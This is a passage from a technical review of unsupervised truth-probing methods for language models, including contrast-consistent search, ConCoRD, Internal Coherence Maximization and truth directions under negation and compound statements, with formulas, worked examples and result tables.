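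$$L = \left(1 - \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j\right)^2 + \left(-\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \log p_j\right)^2.$$

The second part replaces the confidence loss and is zero only when every output is 0 or 1. Together, the two parts allow $k$ labellings per question, one for each answer that could be correct.

The rule also fixes the probe's orientation. If a probe gives 1 to the correct answer and 0 to the other three, the reversed probe gives 0, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 3 rather than 1, for a consistency loss of 4. But a probe that picks out some other property, such as being the longest answer, can satisfy the rule equally well, since exactly one answer is usually the longest.

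Because of the confidence part, the loss is lower for a probe that rejects all four answers to a question than for one that reports coherent ignorance. Someone with no idea which of the four is right should give each 0.25, which yields a loss of 1.92 with natural logarithms. Giving each answer 0.02 yields only 0.94.

On RACE, a set of four-option reading comprehension questions from English exams in China, the project's probe averaged 25.9% accuracy over six models, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The best setting reached 36.2%, compared with 43.6% for a supervised probe. The project's abstract gives 0.436 as its main result, but in the tables that number appears only for the supervised probe.

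One comparison by Zancaneli and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of the sum rule. They ran ordinary CCS on each option separately, contrasting "The correct answer is A" with "The correct answer is not A", and picked the option with the highest score. This gave 29.6% accuracy, against 36.2% for the version with the sum rule. The difference is too small to show that the sum rule helps, because each test used about 250 questions and changing only the number of random restarts from 15 to 25 raised the sum-rule version's accuracy from 26.4% to 36.2%.

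*A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) also uses mutual exclusivity, for questions with two classes. It reports large improvements in classification without labels, but it combines the constraint with new loss functions, an ensemble of probes from different layers, and a pretraining step that breaks the symmetry between the class labels. The overall improvement therefore does not show how much exclusivity contributed.

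### Correcting a model's answers

Methods that use a model's answers and ignore its activations have used much more logic. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early example, ConCoRD. The paper's motivating example was Macaw, a question-answering model that answered "yes" when asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether a bird has feet, but "no" when asked whether a sparrow has feet.

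ConCoRD gives the model a batch of questions and records its answers with their probabilities. A second model, trained to detect when one sentence entails or contradicts another, then estimates the relations between the answers. A solver looks for the set of answers that best fits both the probabilities and the estimated relations.

Each candidate set gets a score, which is a product of factors. A statement labelled true contributes its odds, $p/(1-p)$, and a statement labelled false contributes 1. A relation that the labels violate contributes one minus the second model's confidence in it, and a relation they satisfy contributes 1. For example, suppose Macaw gives 0.9 to "a sparrow is a bird" and 0.4 to "a sparrow has feet", and the second model is 95% confident that the first statement entails the second. With equal weight on the two models, the scores are:

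| A sparrow is a bird | A sparrow has feet | Without the relation | With the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 6 | 6 |
| true | false | 9 | 0.45 |
| false | true | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| false | false | 1 | 1 |

The relation changes the best row from the second to the first. Logic alone rules out only the second row. Because the model is confident that "a sparrow is a bird", ConCoRD selects the row in which the sparrow is a bird and has feet, rather than one in which it isn't a bird.

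Mitchell and colleagues tested this on BeliefBank, which contains 12,636 facts about 85 entities and a set of hand-collected entailments such as "if something is a bird, it has feet". They measured accuracy with F1, a score that balances missed truths against false alarms, because most of the correct answers were "no". They also ran ConCoRD with the hand-collected entailments in place of the estimated ones:

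| Version of Macaw | Original F1 | Estimated relations | Hand-collected relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.862 |
| 3B | 0.855 | 0.931 | 0.905 |

The last column better measures what the logic contributed. It shows an improvement of 0.031 for the first model and 0.050 for the second, compared with 0.083 and 0.076 when a separate model supplied the relations. The relation model may have found true relations missing from the hand-collected set, or it may have added its own knowledge about birds and feet. In either case, a large share of ConCoRD's improvement came from information that was in neither the answering model's answers nor the hand-collected rules. The researchers also used labelled facts to choose how much weight to give the answering model and the relation model.

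*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to newer models. Given some premises, the model must say whether a hypothesis is true, false or unknown. The method also prompts the model with the hypothesis's negation, for which "true" and "false" should swap and "unknown" should stay the same. If the model still answers "unknown" to both after a second look, the method prompts it to say directly whether the premises entail each one. On 204 logic problems, accuracy rose from 63.7% to 68.1% for GPT-5.2 and from 42.2% to 49.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

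These gains also have more than one possible cause. The method made between four and five calls to the model per problem, instead of one, and Huang and colleagues didn't compare it with other ways of using those calls. Some of the extra prompts also included an instruction to treat "unknown" as a last resort. That alone would help a model that answered "unknown" on 75.5% of the problems, as Claude did. The instruction also has a drawback, since Claude gave definite answers to 21 undecidable problems, up from 13.

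Other methods build logical rules into the training of the model itself. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) converts first-order logic rules into loss functions for a model that judges whether one sentence entails another. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) fine-tunes Macaw on a logical loss and reports better factual accuracy and consistency than either the original model or a variant of ConCoRD. Such training changes the model's answers, whereas a probe is meant to detect what an unchanged model already represents.

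### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) has the best results of any method here, and uses very little logic. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together according to the language model, then fine-tune the model on those labels. The search maximises

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - I.$$

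The sum is called mutual predictability. To compute each term, the researchers show the model all the other examples with their labels and record the probability it gives to the label $y_i$ of the remaining example $x_i$. $I$ counts contradictions between pairs of labels. For maths problems and factual questions, the only rule is that two different answers to the same question can't both be true. For comparisons, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true.

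Mutual predictability fails when every label is "true", because each label is then easy to predict from the others. The paper illustrates how the logical term helps with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same two claims about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Labelling them all "true" produces two contradictions. The logic still allows four labellings, including one that labels lying and cheating as more harmless. The method selects the intended labelling because the model has learned what "harmless" means and so assigns those labels a higher probability.

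The search starts from a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It always accepts a change that raises the score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, though less often as the search goes on. The repair step matters because the score penalises contradictions only lightly. Wen and colleagues start with $\alpha = 50$, and the formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so a contradiction lowers the score as much as a fall in one label's probability from 0.90 to about 0.865. They found that maximising the score without repairs left many contradictions.

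The accuracies with Llama 3 models were:

| Dataset | ICM | Trained on provided labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| GSM8K (maths solutions) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Alpaca (helpful and harmless replies) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

The provided labels were the correct ones for the first two datasets and individual human judgements for Alpaca. ICM's advantage over CCS is large, but the two methods differ in almost every way. CCS fits a linear probe to fixed activations, while ICM fine-tunes the whole model and can use the task's wording to infer which concept the labels should follow.

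Wen and colleagues tested the logical term by removing it. On TruthfulQA, results became only moderately worse, because the search rarely gave every example the same label. On Alpaca, the search almost always gave every example the same label, so the logical term was essential. They report that removing the term often leaves the best achievable performance unchanged but makes results more variable, and they credit mutual predictability with most of the method's success. The logical term blocks a degenerate solution, much as the confidence loss does in CCS.

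A method that uses less compute supports the same conclusion. Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapped few-shot prompting, in which a model labels examples, then relabels them with its earlier labels included in the prompts. As they describe it, the procedure has no logical check, yet its labels are often about as accurate as ICM's. It also shares the weakness we would expect from a method that picks up whatever feature makes labels predictable. On a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions, it ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

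*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) develops the theory of ICM by treating mutual predictability as an approximation to the joint probability of all the labels. The two can differ when a model is sure that two labels match but has no idea which value they share. Each label is then certain given the other, but the joint probability of either matching pair is one half. "Coherence" here means the probability a model assigns to a set of labels, and a set can be likely without obeying the axioms of probability.

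*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies ICM to personas, including people from different countries. On a survey of global opinions, ICM's labels led to 71.7% accuracy at predicting a persona's answers, compared with 71.2% for the correct labels. Labels that were equally accurate but less coherent did worse. The benefit was large for Turkey and Jordan, but there was none for Nigeria or Russia. The result is useful for modeling different opinions, but it casts doubt on whether coherence will pick out a model's own beliefs, because the same search finds whichever viewpoint the prompt specifies.

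### A loss for all the axioms

Hess and Levine (2024) give the most complete proposal for probes in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*. They measure the distance from a probe's outputs to the nearest coherent set of credences. For a statement and its negation, twice the squared distance equals the consistency loss in CCS. With more statements, the same measure covers conjunction, disjunction and every other logical relation between them, so no connective needs a separate penalty.

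The earlier probe gave 0.7 to rain, 0.6 to wind and 0.8 to their conjunction. The nearest coherent credences are 0.7 for all three, which raises wind by 0.1 and lowers the conjunction by 0.1. Twice the squared distance is 0.04, the same as the loss from the bounds.

The distance also detects errors that the bounds miss. For the earlier example of three statements with credence 0.5 and pairwise conjunctions with credence 0, the nearest coherent credences are 5/12 for each statement and 1/12 for each conjunction, so the loss is about 0.083.

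Hess and Levine suggest applying this to several related events at once, with several phrasings of each and a separate probe for each layer. They think a language model's beliefs may come from internal heuristics that sometimes conflict. If the probes' outputs nearly form a single probability distribution, we might say that the model has beliefs about those events. If they don't come close, the model may have no such beliefs, or the probes may have found the wrong heuristics. Hess and Levine also keep a term that rewards decisive outputs, but they are unsure what form it should take for more than two statements.

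No published experiment appears to train a probe with a full conjunction or disjunction loss. Canavan and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that they hadn't studied more sophisticated consistency properties. The forum post *CCS on compound sentences* reports tests of probes on conjunctions and disjunctions, but those probes were trained on the original CCS loss.

The experiment needs a control for the data, because adding compound sentences changes what the probe trains on even if the loss stays the same. A fair comparison would train two probes on the same simple and compound sentences, each paired with its negation, and include the losses that link compounds to their parts for only one probe.

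## Truth probes on negated statements

CCS depends on negation, so it matters how truth probes behave on sentences that contain "not". Most of the evidence comes from supervised probes. A probe trained only on affirmative statements often does badly on negated ones, and sometimes it ranks almost all the false ones above the true ones.

### The tests on LLaMA 30b

Levinstein and Herrmann started from work by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who had collected 6,084 true and false statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks on activations for five of these subjects and tested them on the sixth. These probes did fairly well, which suggested that they had learned something more general than facts about one subject.

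*Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* describes a reconstruction of this method on LLaMA 30b, using activations from three late layers and an extra set of 10,000 statements about capitals. The probes again generally did well on subjects missing from their training data.

Negating some of the scientific facts and some of the statements about companies produced two new sets, NegFacts and NegCompanies. About half of the statements in each set are true, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%. Probes trained on the original sets, which are almost entirely affirmative, were tested on both new sets at three layers and scored below chance in five of the six tests.

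A score below chance is more informative than a score of 50%. A probe that detected only true sentences without the word "not" would label every negated sentence false and be right about half the time. A probe that ignored "not" would be wrong about almost every negated sentence, because it would label sentences like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" true. The results suggest that the probes were partly ignoring "not", although a score just below 50% could also be an accident.

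Levinstein and Herrmann then added some negations to the training data. They trained one group of probes on all the affirmative sets and NegCompanies, and tested them on NegFacts. For a second group, they swapped the two negated sets. Performance was still surprisingly poor, even though the training data now contained the affirmative version of every test sentence. But the 550 sentences in NegCompanies made up only about 3% of the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann expected that more negations would probably produce better probes, but their deeper worry was that some other untested kind of sentence would then cause the same problem.

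### One direction for truth and one that flips

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explains the failure geometrically. Bürger and colleagues found two truth directions, which are directions in activation space along which true and false statements separate. The general direction, $t_G$, separates true statements from false ones in the same order whatever their polarity, meaning whether they are affirmative or negated. The polarity-sensitive direction, $t_P$, separates affirmative statements in that order but negated ones in reverse.

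Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $s$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The model of an activation is then

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau s\, t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation of the dataset that the statement comes from. Affirmative and negated statements are in separate datasets, so each polarity has its own mean.

The base statement is the statement without any "not". The product $\tau s$ is 1 when the base statement is true and −1 when it is false. For example, "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so $\tau s = (-1)(-1) = 1$, and its base statement, "Paris is in France", is true. The direction $t_P$ therefore tracks whether the base statement is true, regardless of whether the sentence affirms or denies it.

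Suppose an activation has just two numbers. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is 2 if the base statement is true and −2 if it is false. The last two columns give the scores from two probes, where a positive score means "true":

| Statement | Activation | Trained on affirmative statements | Trained on both polarities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
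| Paris is in Spain | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |

In the first two rows, the two numbers always have the same sign, so we can't tell from the labels which one matters. The natural choice for a linear probe is the direction of the line joining the two points, which means adding the first number to twice the second. This probe separates the affirmative statements by a wide margin but gets both negated ones wrong.

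With all four rows, the average of the true statements is (1, 0) and the average of the false ones is (−1, 0). The line joining these averages uses only the first number, which correctly separates true from false for both polarities. The second number cancels out because it is higher for true statements of one polarity and for false statements of the other.

The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. True and false affirmative statements differ by $2(t_G + t_P)$, and true and false negated ones by $2(t_G - t_P)$. A probe that points along $t_G + t_P$ therefore separates negated statements by an amount proportional to

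$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2.$$

If $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, the probe still works on negated statements. If the two directions have equal length, it can't tell true negated statements from false ones, and if $t_P$ is longer, it classifies the true ones as false and the false ones as true.

This may also explain why a few negations helped so little on LLaMA 30b. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the training statements are negated, and half of the negated statements and half of the others are true. The line joining the averages then points along $t_G + (1-2q)\,t_P$. In the example, this probe gives "Paris is not in Spain" a score of $1 - 4(1-2q)$, which is positive only if $q$ is above 3/8. At 3% negations, the probe still gets negated statements backwards. This calculation is only suggestive for the LLaMA 30b probes, because they were neural networks, which can fit a small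 group of unusual sentences separately.

To test the model, Bürger and colleagues used six sets of statements, on cities, Spanish words, chemical symbols, animals, inventors and general facts, and inserted "not" to make six more. They recorded the activation of the last token at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. They estimated both directions by least squares on all but one topic, and measured how well each direction separated true from false statements on the topic left out. The AUROC along $t_G$ was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along $t_P$ it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, where 0 means that every false statement scored above every true one. Five other language models, from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families, had a similar pair of directions.

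Bürger and colleagues turned this into a lie detector called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the algorithm as needing two labels for each training statement, one for truth and one for polarity. The algorithm finds a direction for each label, and a final classifier combines a statement's positions along the two directions. Bürger and colleagues report 94% accuracy, both on simple factual statements and on lies the model told in more realistic situations.

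Polarity labels are easy to get, since a program can look for the word "not". The negation constraint can partly replace the truth labels. In the contrast pair "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", the second number in the example is 2 for both sentences. A probe that uses this number returns nearly 1 for both, so the consistency loss is nearly 1. The constraint therefore excludes the feature that misled the supervised probes.

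Probes with a low loss on such pairs can't have been reading the base statement, which makes the near-chance accuracy of CCS on LLaMA 30b harder to explain.

### Training on statements and their opposites

Training with both members of such pairs worked well on simpler data. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used statements with little room for confusion, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and studied three LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

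Marks and Tegmark chose which activations to probe by running a model on a prompt with a false statement about Chicago and replacing one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a prompt with a true statement about Toronto. Replacing the activations at the end of the statement, including the one for the full stop, made the model more likely to call the statement true, so they trained their probes on the activations for the full stop.

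"The Geometry of Truth" compares probes trained on statements about cities with probes trained on the same statements plus their negations. Adding the negations improved average accuracy on other datasets, mostly because the probes got better at negated statements about Spanish words. Adding "x is smaller than y" to training data of the form "x is larger than y" also improved accuracy, although neither form contains "not" and both look very different from most of the test sentences. So the benefit doesn't come only from seeing the word "not" in training. Training on opposites also seems to cancel features that agree with truth in one half of the data and disagree in the other.

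One such feature is how likely the text is. Given "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B rates "France" the most probable country to come next, even though it makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and the model's probability for the text was 0.85 across the city statements, −0.63 across their negations, and −0.89 across negated statements about Spanish words. A probe for likely text would therefore behave much like a probe for whether the base statement is true. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on likely and unlikely text, and these did worse than chance on some of the datasets where likely text tends to be false. The probes trained on true and false statements had therefore picked up more than how likely the text is.

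The comparison included CCS, using statements about cities and their negations, or "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, as contrast pairs. On the two larger models, CCS generalised about as well as supervised probes. So the negation constraint can largely replace truth labels when the sentences are clean and the model is capable.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses these directions, by shifting activations along each one while the model judged whether statements about Spanish words were true. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect. A score of 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did genuinely true ones, or the reverse. The mass-mean probe in the table points from the average false statement to the average true one, as in the example with four points. These are the scores for LLaMA-2-13B:

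| Training data | Probe | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Larger than | Mass-mean | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Larger and smaller than | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 |
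| Larger and smaller than | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Adding negations to the city statements increased the probe directions' effect on the model's true-or-false answers. Adding opposites to the number comparisons reduced that effect, even though the probes became more accurate on the same Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising and didn't explain it. For CCS, the result means that a direction can satisfy the negation constraint and classify statements well while having little effect on the model's answers.

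### Two directions or three

Bürger and colleagues had found two directions, but Schouten and Bloem found three. They applied their eigenproblem method to activations from Llama-2-7b, using four versions of each statement about a city. Each version named the correct country or an incorrect one, with or without "not". They looked for directions along which the four activations cancel out.

On cities held out from training, the first direction separated true statements from false ones. The second separated them by whether the base statement was true, and the third by polarity. The third direction doesn't conflict with the earlier result, because Bürger and colleagues subtracted a separate mean for each polarity, which removes polarity.

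The informative result is that each of the three directions lined up with one recognisable property, and the first lined up with truth. The right angles between the directions aren't a finding about the model, because the method always produces them. The number of directions is also unsurprising, because the average activations of four groups can differ in at most three dimensions.

Comparing the four versions also shows which rules could tell these properties apart:

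| Property | When "not" is added | When the country changes from correct to incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | flips | flips |
| Truth of the base statement | stays the same | flips |
| Polarity | flips | stays the same |

The negation rule excludes a probe that tracks whether the base statement is true, because that probe scores a statement and its negation the same. A probe that tracks polarity, meaning whether the statement is negated, can still satisfy the rule, which is why CCS has to subtract the means. Adding a rule that exactly one of the two countries is correct excludes polarity, which a model demonstrably represents. The truth of the base statement satisfies this second rule, so of the three features, only the truth of the full statement satisfies both. A probe that consistently assigned cities to the wrong countries would also satisfy both.

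### Is the model or the probe at fault?

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion that the probes on LLaMA 30b were inadequate. They argue that a simple probe is good enough if the model represents truth the same way in affirmative and negated statements, and that weaker models don't represent it the same way in both.

They used the six topics from Bürger and colleagues and eight Llama models. For each topic, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations of those same statements. One was the neural network from Azaria and Mitchell's work. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5:

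| Model | Successful topics out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruct | 6 |

The choice of probe made almost no difference from the 13B chat model upwards. As a check, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights and trained probes on statements about animals. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so simple probes can't create a truth direction by themselves.

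This is good evidence that the outcome depends heavily on the model, but weaker evidence that Llama 2 7B has no consistent representation of truth. The formula for the four-point example implies that when a probe trained on affirmative statements fails on negated ones, $t_P$ is at least as long as $t_G$ at that layer, but $t_G$ may still be present. Schouten and Bloem found that truth was the leading direction for cities in the same 7B model, using affirmative and negated statements and layer 16, whereas Bao and colleagues used layer 12 for the base version. The threshold of 0.5 is also very low, so a topic could count as "successful" even if its probe is nearly useless on negated statements.

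The two readings have different consequences for CCS. If a model has no common direction for truth in affirmative and negated statements, a linear probe can't satisfy the negation constraint by reading truth, and the search will find something else. That would explain the CCS results on LLaMA 30b, an older model. But if the model represents the base statement more strongly than truth, the constraint should be most useful in such models, because it removes the stronger feature. The 7B result on cities favours this second reading, at least for simple statements.

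### How the two directions change across layers

The relative lengths of $t_G$ and $t_P$ change from layer to layer. Marks and Tegmark had already found in LLaMA-2-13B that, in early layers, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles further on and pointed the same way in later layers. The formula predicts this sequence if $t_P$ starts out longer than $t_G$, then equals it in length, and ends up shorter.

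Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured the change layer by layer. They studied four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, focusing on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Their tasks ranged from single facts about cities, through negations and compounds, to counting problems and arithmetic with up to three operations. For each task and layer, they trained a linear probe on the final token's activation.

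Probes trained on affirmative facts were nearly perfect on other affirmative facts from layer 4 onwards. On negated facts, they had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, but they generalised well by the middle layers.

Poulis and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation related to truth lay along each of the two directions:

| Layer | Along $t_G$ | Along $t_P$ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.1 | about 0.38 |
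| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |

By layer 16, $t_G$ accounted for a larger share than $t_P$, which was shrinking. If these shares are roughly proportional to the squared lengths of the directions, the formula gives an inverted probe at layer 7 and a probe near chance at layer 12. Bürger and colleagues had also found that at layer 12, a direction trained on affirmative statements failed to separate true negated statements from false ones. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of truth directions seems to reflect a transition in the model's processing rather than a universal property of how models represent truth.

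A probe that is nearly always right on affirmative statements and nearly always wrong on negated ones must be tracking whether the statement would be true without the "not". Plausibly, the model first retrieves whether, for example, Paris and France belong together, and applies the "not" several layers later. Polarity alone, which the early probes have been described as capturing, couldn't separate "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Spain", since both are affirmative.

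The choice of layer therefore matters when negation is used as a training constraint. In the early layers, the constraint removes the strongest feature related to truth, and what remains along the general truth direction $t_G$ may be weaker than other differences between a sentence and its negation. CCS tends to favour directions with a lot of variation, so it could easily pick one of those differences instead. In the middle layers, $t_G$ is stronger and CCS is more likely to find it.

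The choice of layer can't explain every failure, though. The probes on LLaMA 30b used activations from roughly the last nine layers, where truth should long since have separated from the base statement if that model behaved like Llama 3.1. The difference could be due to the older model or more confusing test sentences. Poulis and colleagues tested only fairly small models, and they point out that truth might also be present in a form that a linear probe on the last token would miss.

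The prompt also affects truth directions. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for simple and negated facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the prompt. Probes trained on plain statements then lost much of their accuracy at some layers. Results for a plain sentence and its negation may therefore not carry over to CCS applied to questions.

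### Negated statements followed by "Yes" or "No"

When the contrast pairs add "Yes" or "No" to the same statement, the negation constraint no longer excludes a probe that ignores "not":

| Text | Correct output | Output if the probe ignores "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in France. No | 0 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France. Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France. No | 1 | 0 |

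Each pair sums to one in both columns, so both have zero loss. To exclude the last column, a researcher has to compare the affirmative statement with the negated one. "Paris is in France. Yes" and "Paris is not in France. No" make the same claim, so they should get the same output.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) measure this kind of agreement in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. In their method, polarity-aware CCS, they train an ordinary CCS probe and then check it on pairs of safe and harmful statements. Some pairs consist of a statement and its negation, while others express opposing views in different words, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and the claim that women are too emotional to lead.

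Let $y$ and $n$ be the probe's outputs for the safe statement followed by "Yes" and by "No", and let $\bar y$ and $\bar n$ be the outputs for the harmful one. The two metrics are

$$\text{Polar Consistency} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(y - \bar n)^2 + (n - \bar y)^2\right]\cdot \text{sign}(y - \bar y)\cdot \text{sign}(\bar n - n),$$

$$\text{Contradiction Index} = y\,\bar y + n\,\bar n.$$

The part of Polar Consistency in square brackets is small when the probe gives about the same output for accepting one statement as for rejecting the other. For statements that are strict negations, this part is the sum of two equivalence losses. Polar Consistency should be close to zero, and its signs make it negative if the probe prefers the safe statement with one ending and the harmful one with the other. The Contradiction Index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both, so lower values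 are better.

The first row below comes from Sadiekh and colleagues, and the other rows apply their formulas to further cases:

| Probe | $y$, $n$, $\bar y$, $\bar n$ | Polar Consistency | Contradiction Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and consistent | 0.92, 0.08, 0.11, 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Unsure but coherent | 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
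| Nearly ignores "not" | 0.9, 0.1, 0.89, 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Polar Consistency can't distinguish a good probe from one that always returns 0.5. It is also unstable for a probe that nearly ignores "not", where changing the last output from 0.11 to 0.09 moves the score from 0.62 to −0.64. The Contradiction Index does better in both cases, but it penalises coherent uncertainty, much as the confidence loss does. Sadiekh and colleagues interpret the index as the probability that the model agrees with both statements or disagrees with both, which would be right only if the two statements were independent. A statement and its negation can't be independent unless one of them is certain.

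They applied the metrics to 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. In the models with at least 2 billion parameters, 28% of layers separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy, compared with 1.6% in the smaller models. As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed Polar Consistency by 0.274 on average and the Contradiction Index by 0.322. The differences between negated pairs and reworded pairs were much smaller, at 0.030 and 0.073.

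The control shows that "not" meaningfully affected the probes' outputs, since replacing it should have made little difference if they had ignored it. The probes also couldn't have succeeded just by detecting the word. It appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so a probe that used only the word's presence would be about 53% accurate. But the probes separated harmful statements from safe ones, and a direction for harmfulness or social acceptability could do that without tracking truth.

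Sadiekh and colleagues use the metrics only to evaluate probes and leave the CCS loss unchanged. The part of Polar Consistency in square brackets could also serve as a training loss without truth labels, and it would exclude the probe that ignores "not". This loss would be valid only for strict negations, since someone can coherently reject two opposing views. The wording would also need care, because "Paris is not in Spain. No." can mean either that the statement is wrong or that Paris is indeed not in Spain.

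## Truth probes on conjunctions and disjunctions

Losses for "and" and "or" can help find a truth probe only if the model's activations distinguish true compounds from false ones at the layer and token that the probe reads. If the activations there don't yet encode whether "Paris is in France and Rome is in Norway" is true, the losses will push the probe towards some other feature of the sentence.

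### Contrast-consistent search on pairs of answers

The most direct test comes from the forum post on compound sentences. It uses TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with several correct and incorrect answers, and joins two answers to the same question with "and" or "or". For example, an item might claim that the correct answer to a question about even numbers is both "Even numbers are divisible by two" and "Even numbers are not divisible by three". Each contrast pair consists of the same text ending in "True" and in "False". The dataset has 1,634 items with a single answer, 1,564 with "and" and 1,591 with "or", and half of each kind are correct.

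The author ran about 500 evaluations of CCS probes, with the original losses, on Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. The activations for Llama 2 came from layer 40 of 80. Probes with random weights served as a floor, and logistic regression on the correct labels as a ceiling. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

| Model | Tested on | Random | CCS trained on single answers | CCS trained on "and" | CCS trained on "or" | Supervised |
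|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Single answers | 60.2 | 75.9 | 60.5 | 71.9 | 97.9 |
| Llama 2 | "and" | 58.4 | 74.8 | 61.7 | 67.4 | 97.4 |
| Llama 2 | "or" | 56.4 | 63.8 | 56.4 | 61.5 | 97.2 |
| Llama 3 | Single answers | 65.4 | 75.9 | 74.3 | 74.1 | 97.7 |
| Llama 3 | "and" | 57.3 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 3 | "or" | 55.1 | 61.0 | 57.9 | 60.0 | 96.9 |

The random probes score above 50%, presumably because each is scored in the better of its two orientations. On Llama 3, CCS reached about 75% on single answers and "and" items, whichever kind of item it was trained on. On "or" items, it did little better than the random probes. Each CCS figure for Llama 3 is an average of only six runs.

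The author concluded that on Llama 2, probes are unlikely to transfer from single answers to compounds or vice versa. Probes trained on single answers were 74.8% accurate on "and" items, compared with 61.7% for probes trained on the "and" items themselves. This suggests that Llama 2 had a direction that classified conjunctions fairly well, but that CCS usually didn't find it when trained on conjunctions.

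On Llama 2, probes trained on all three kinds of item together did worse on every kind than probes trained on single answers alone, with a fall from 74.8% to 64.4% on "and". On Llama 3, the extra training data made almost no difference. An experiment with a compound loss would need the probes trained on all three kinds as its control. On Llama 2, the compound loss would have to make up for the harm done by the extra data before it could show any benefit.

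### The loss that the post proposes

The post suggests two new penalties for future work, which its author had not tested:

$$L_{\text{conj}} = \left(p(A \land B) - p(A)\,p(B)\right)^2,$$

$$L_{\text{disj}} = \left(p(A \lor B) - p(A) - p(B) + p(A)\,p(B)\right)^2.$$

These are the product rules for independent statements, but coherence doesn't require independence. With credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.6 in wind, the rules give 0.42 for "and" and 0.88 for "or". A forecaster who expects wind only when it rains would coherently give 0.6 for "and" and 0.7 for "or", yet would incur a loss of about 0.065.

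Independence is an especially poor assumption for two answers to the same question. Suppose exactly one of two answers must be right, and a model gives each a credence of 0.5. The model should then give a credence of 0 to "both" and 1 to "one or the other". The proposed losses require 0.25 and 0.75 instead, and penalise the coherent credences by 0.125.

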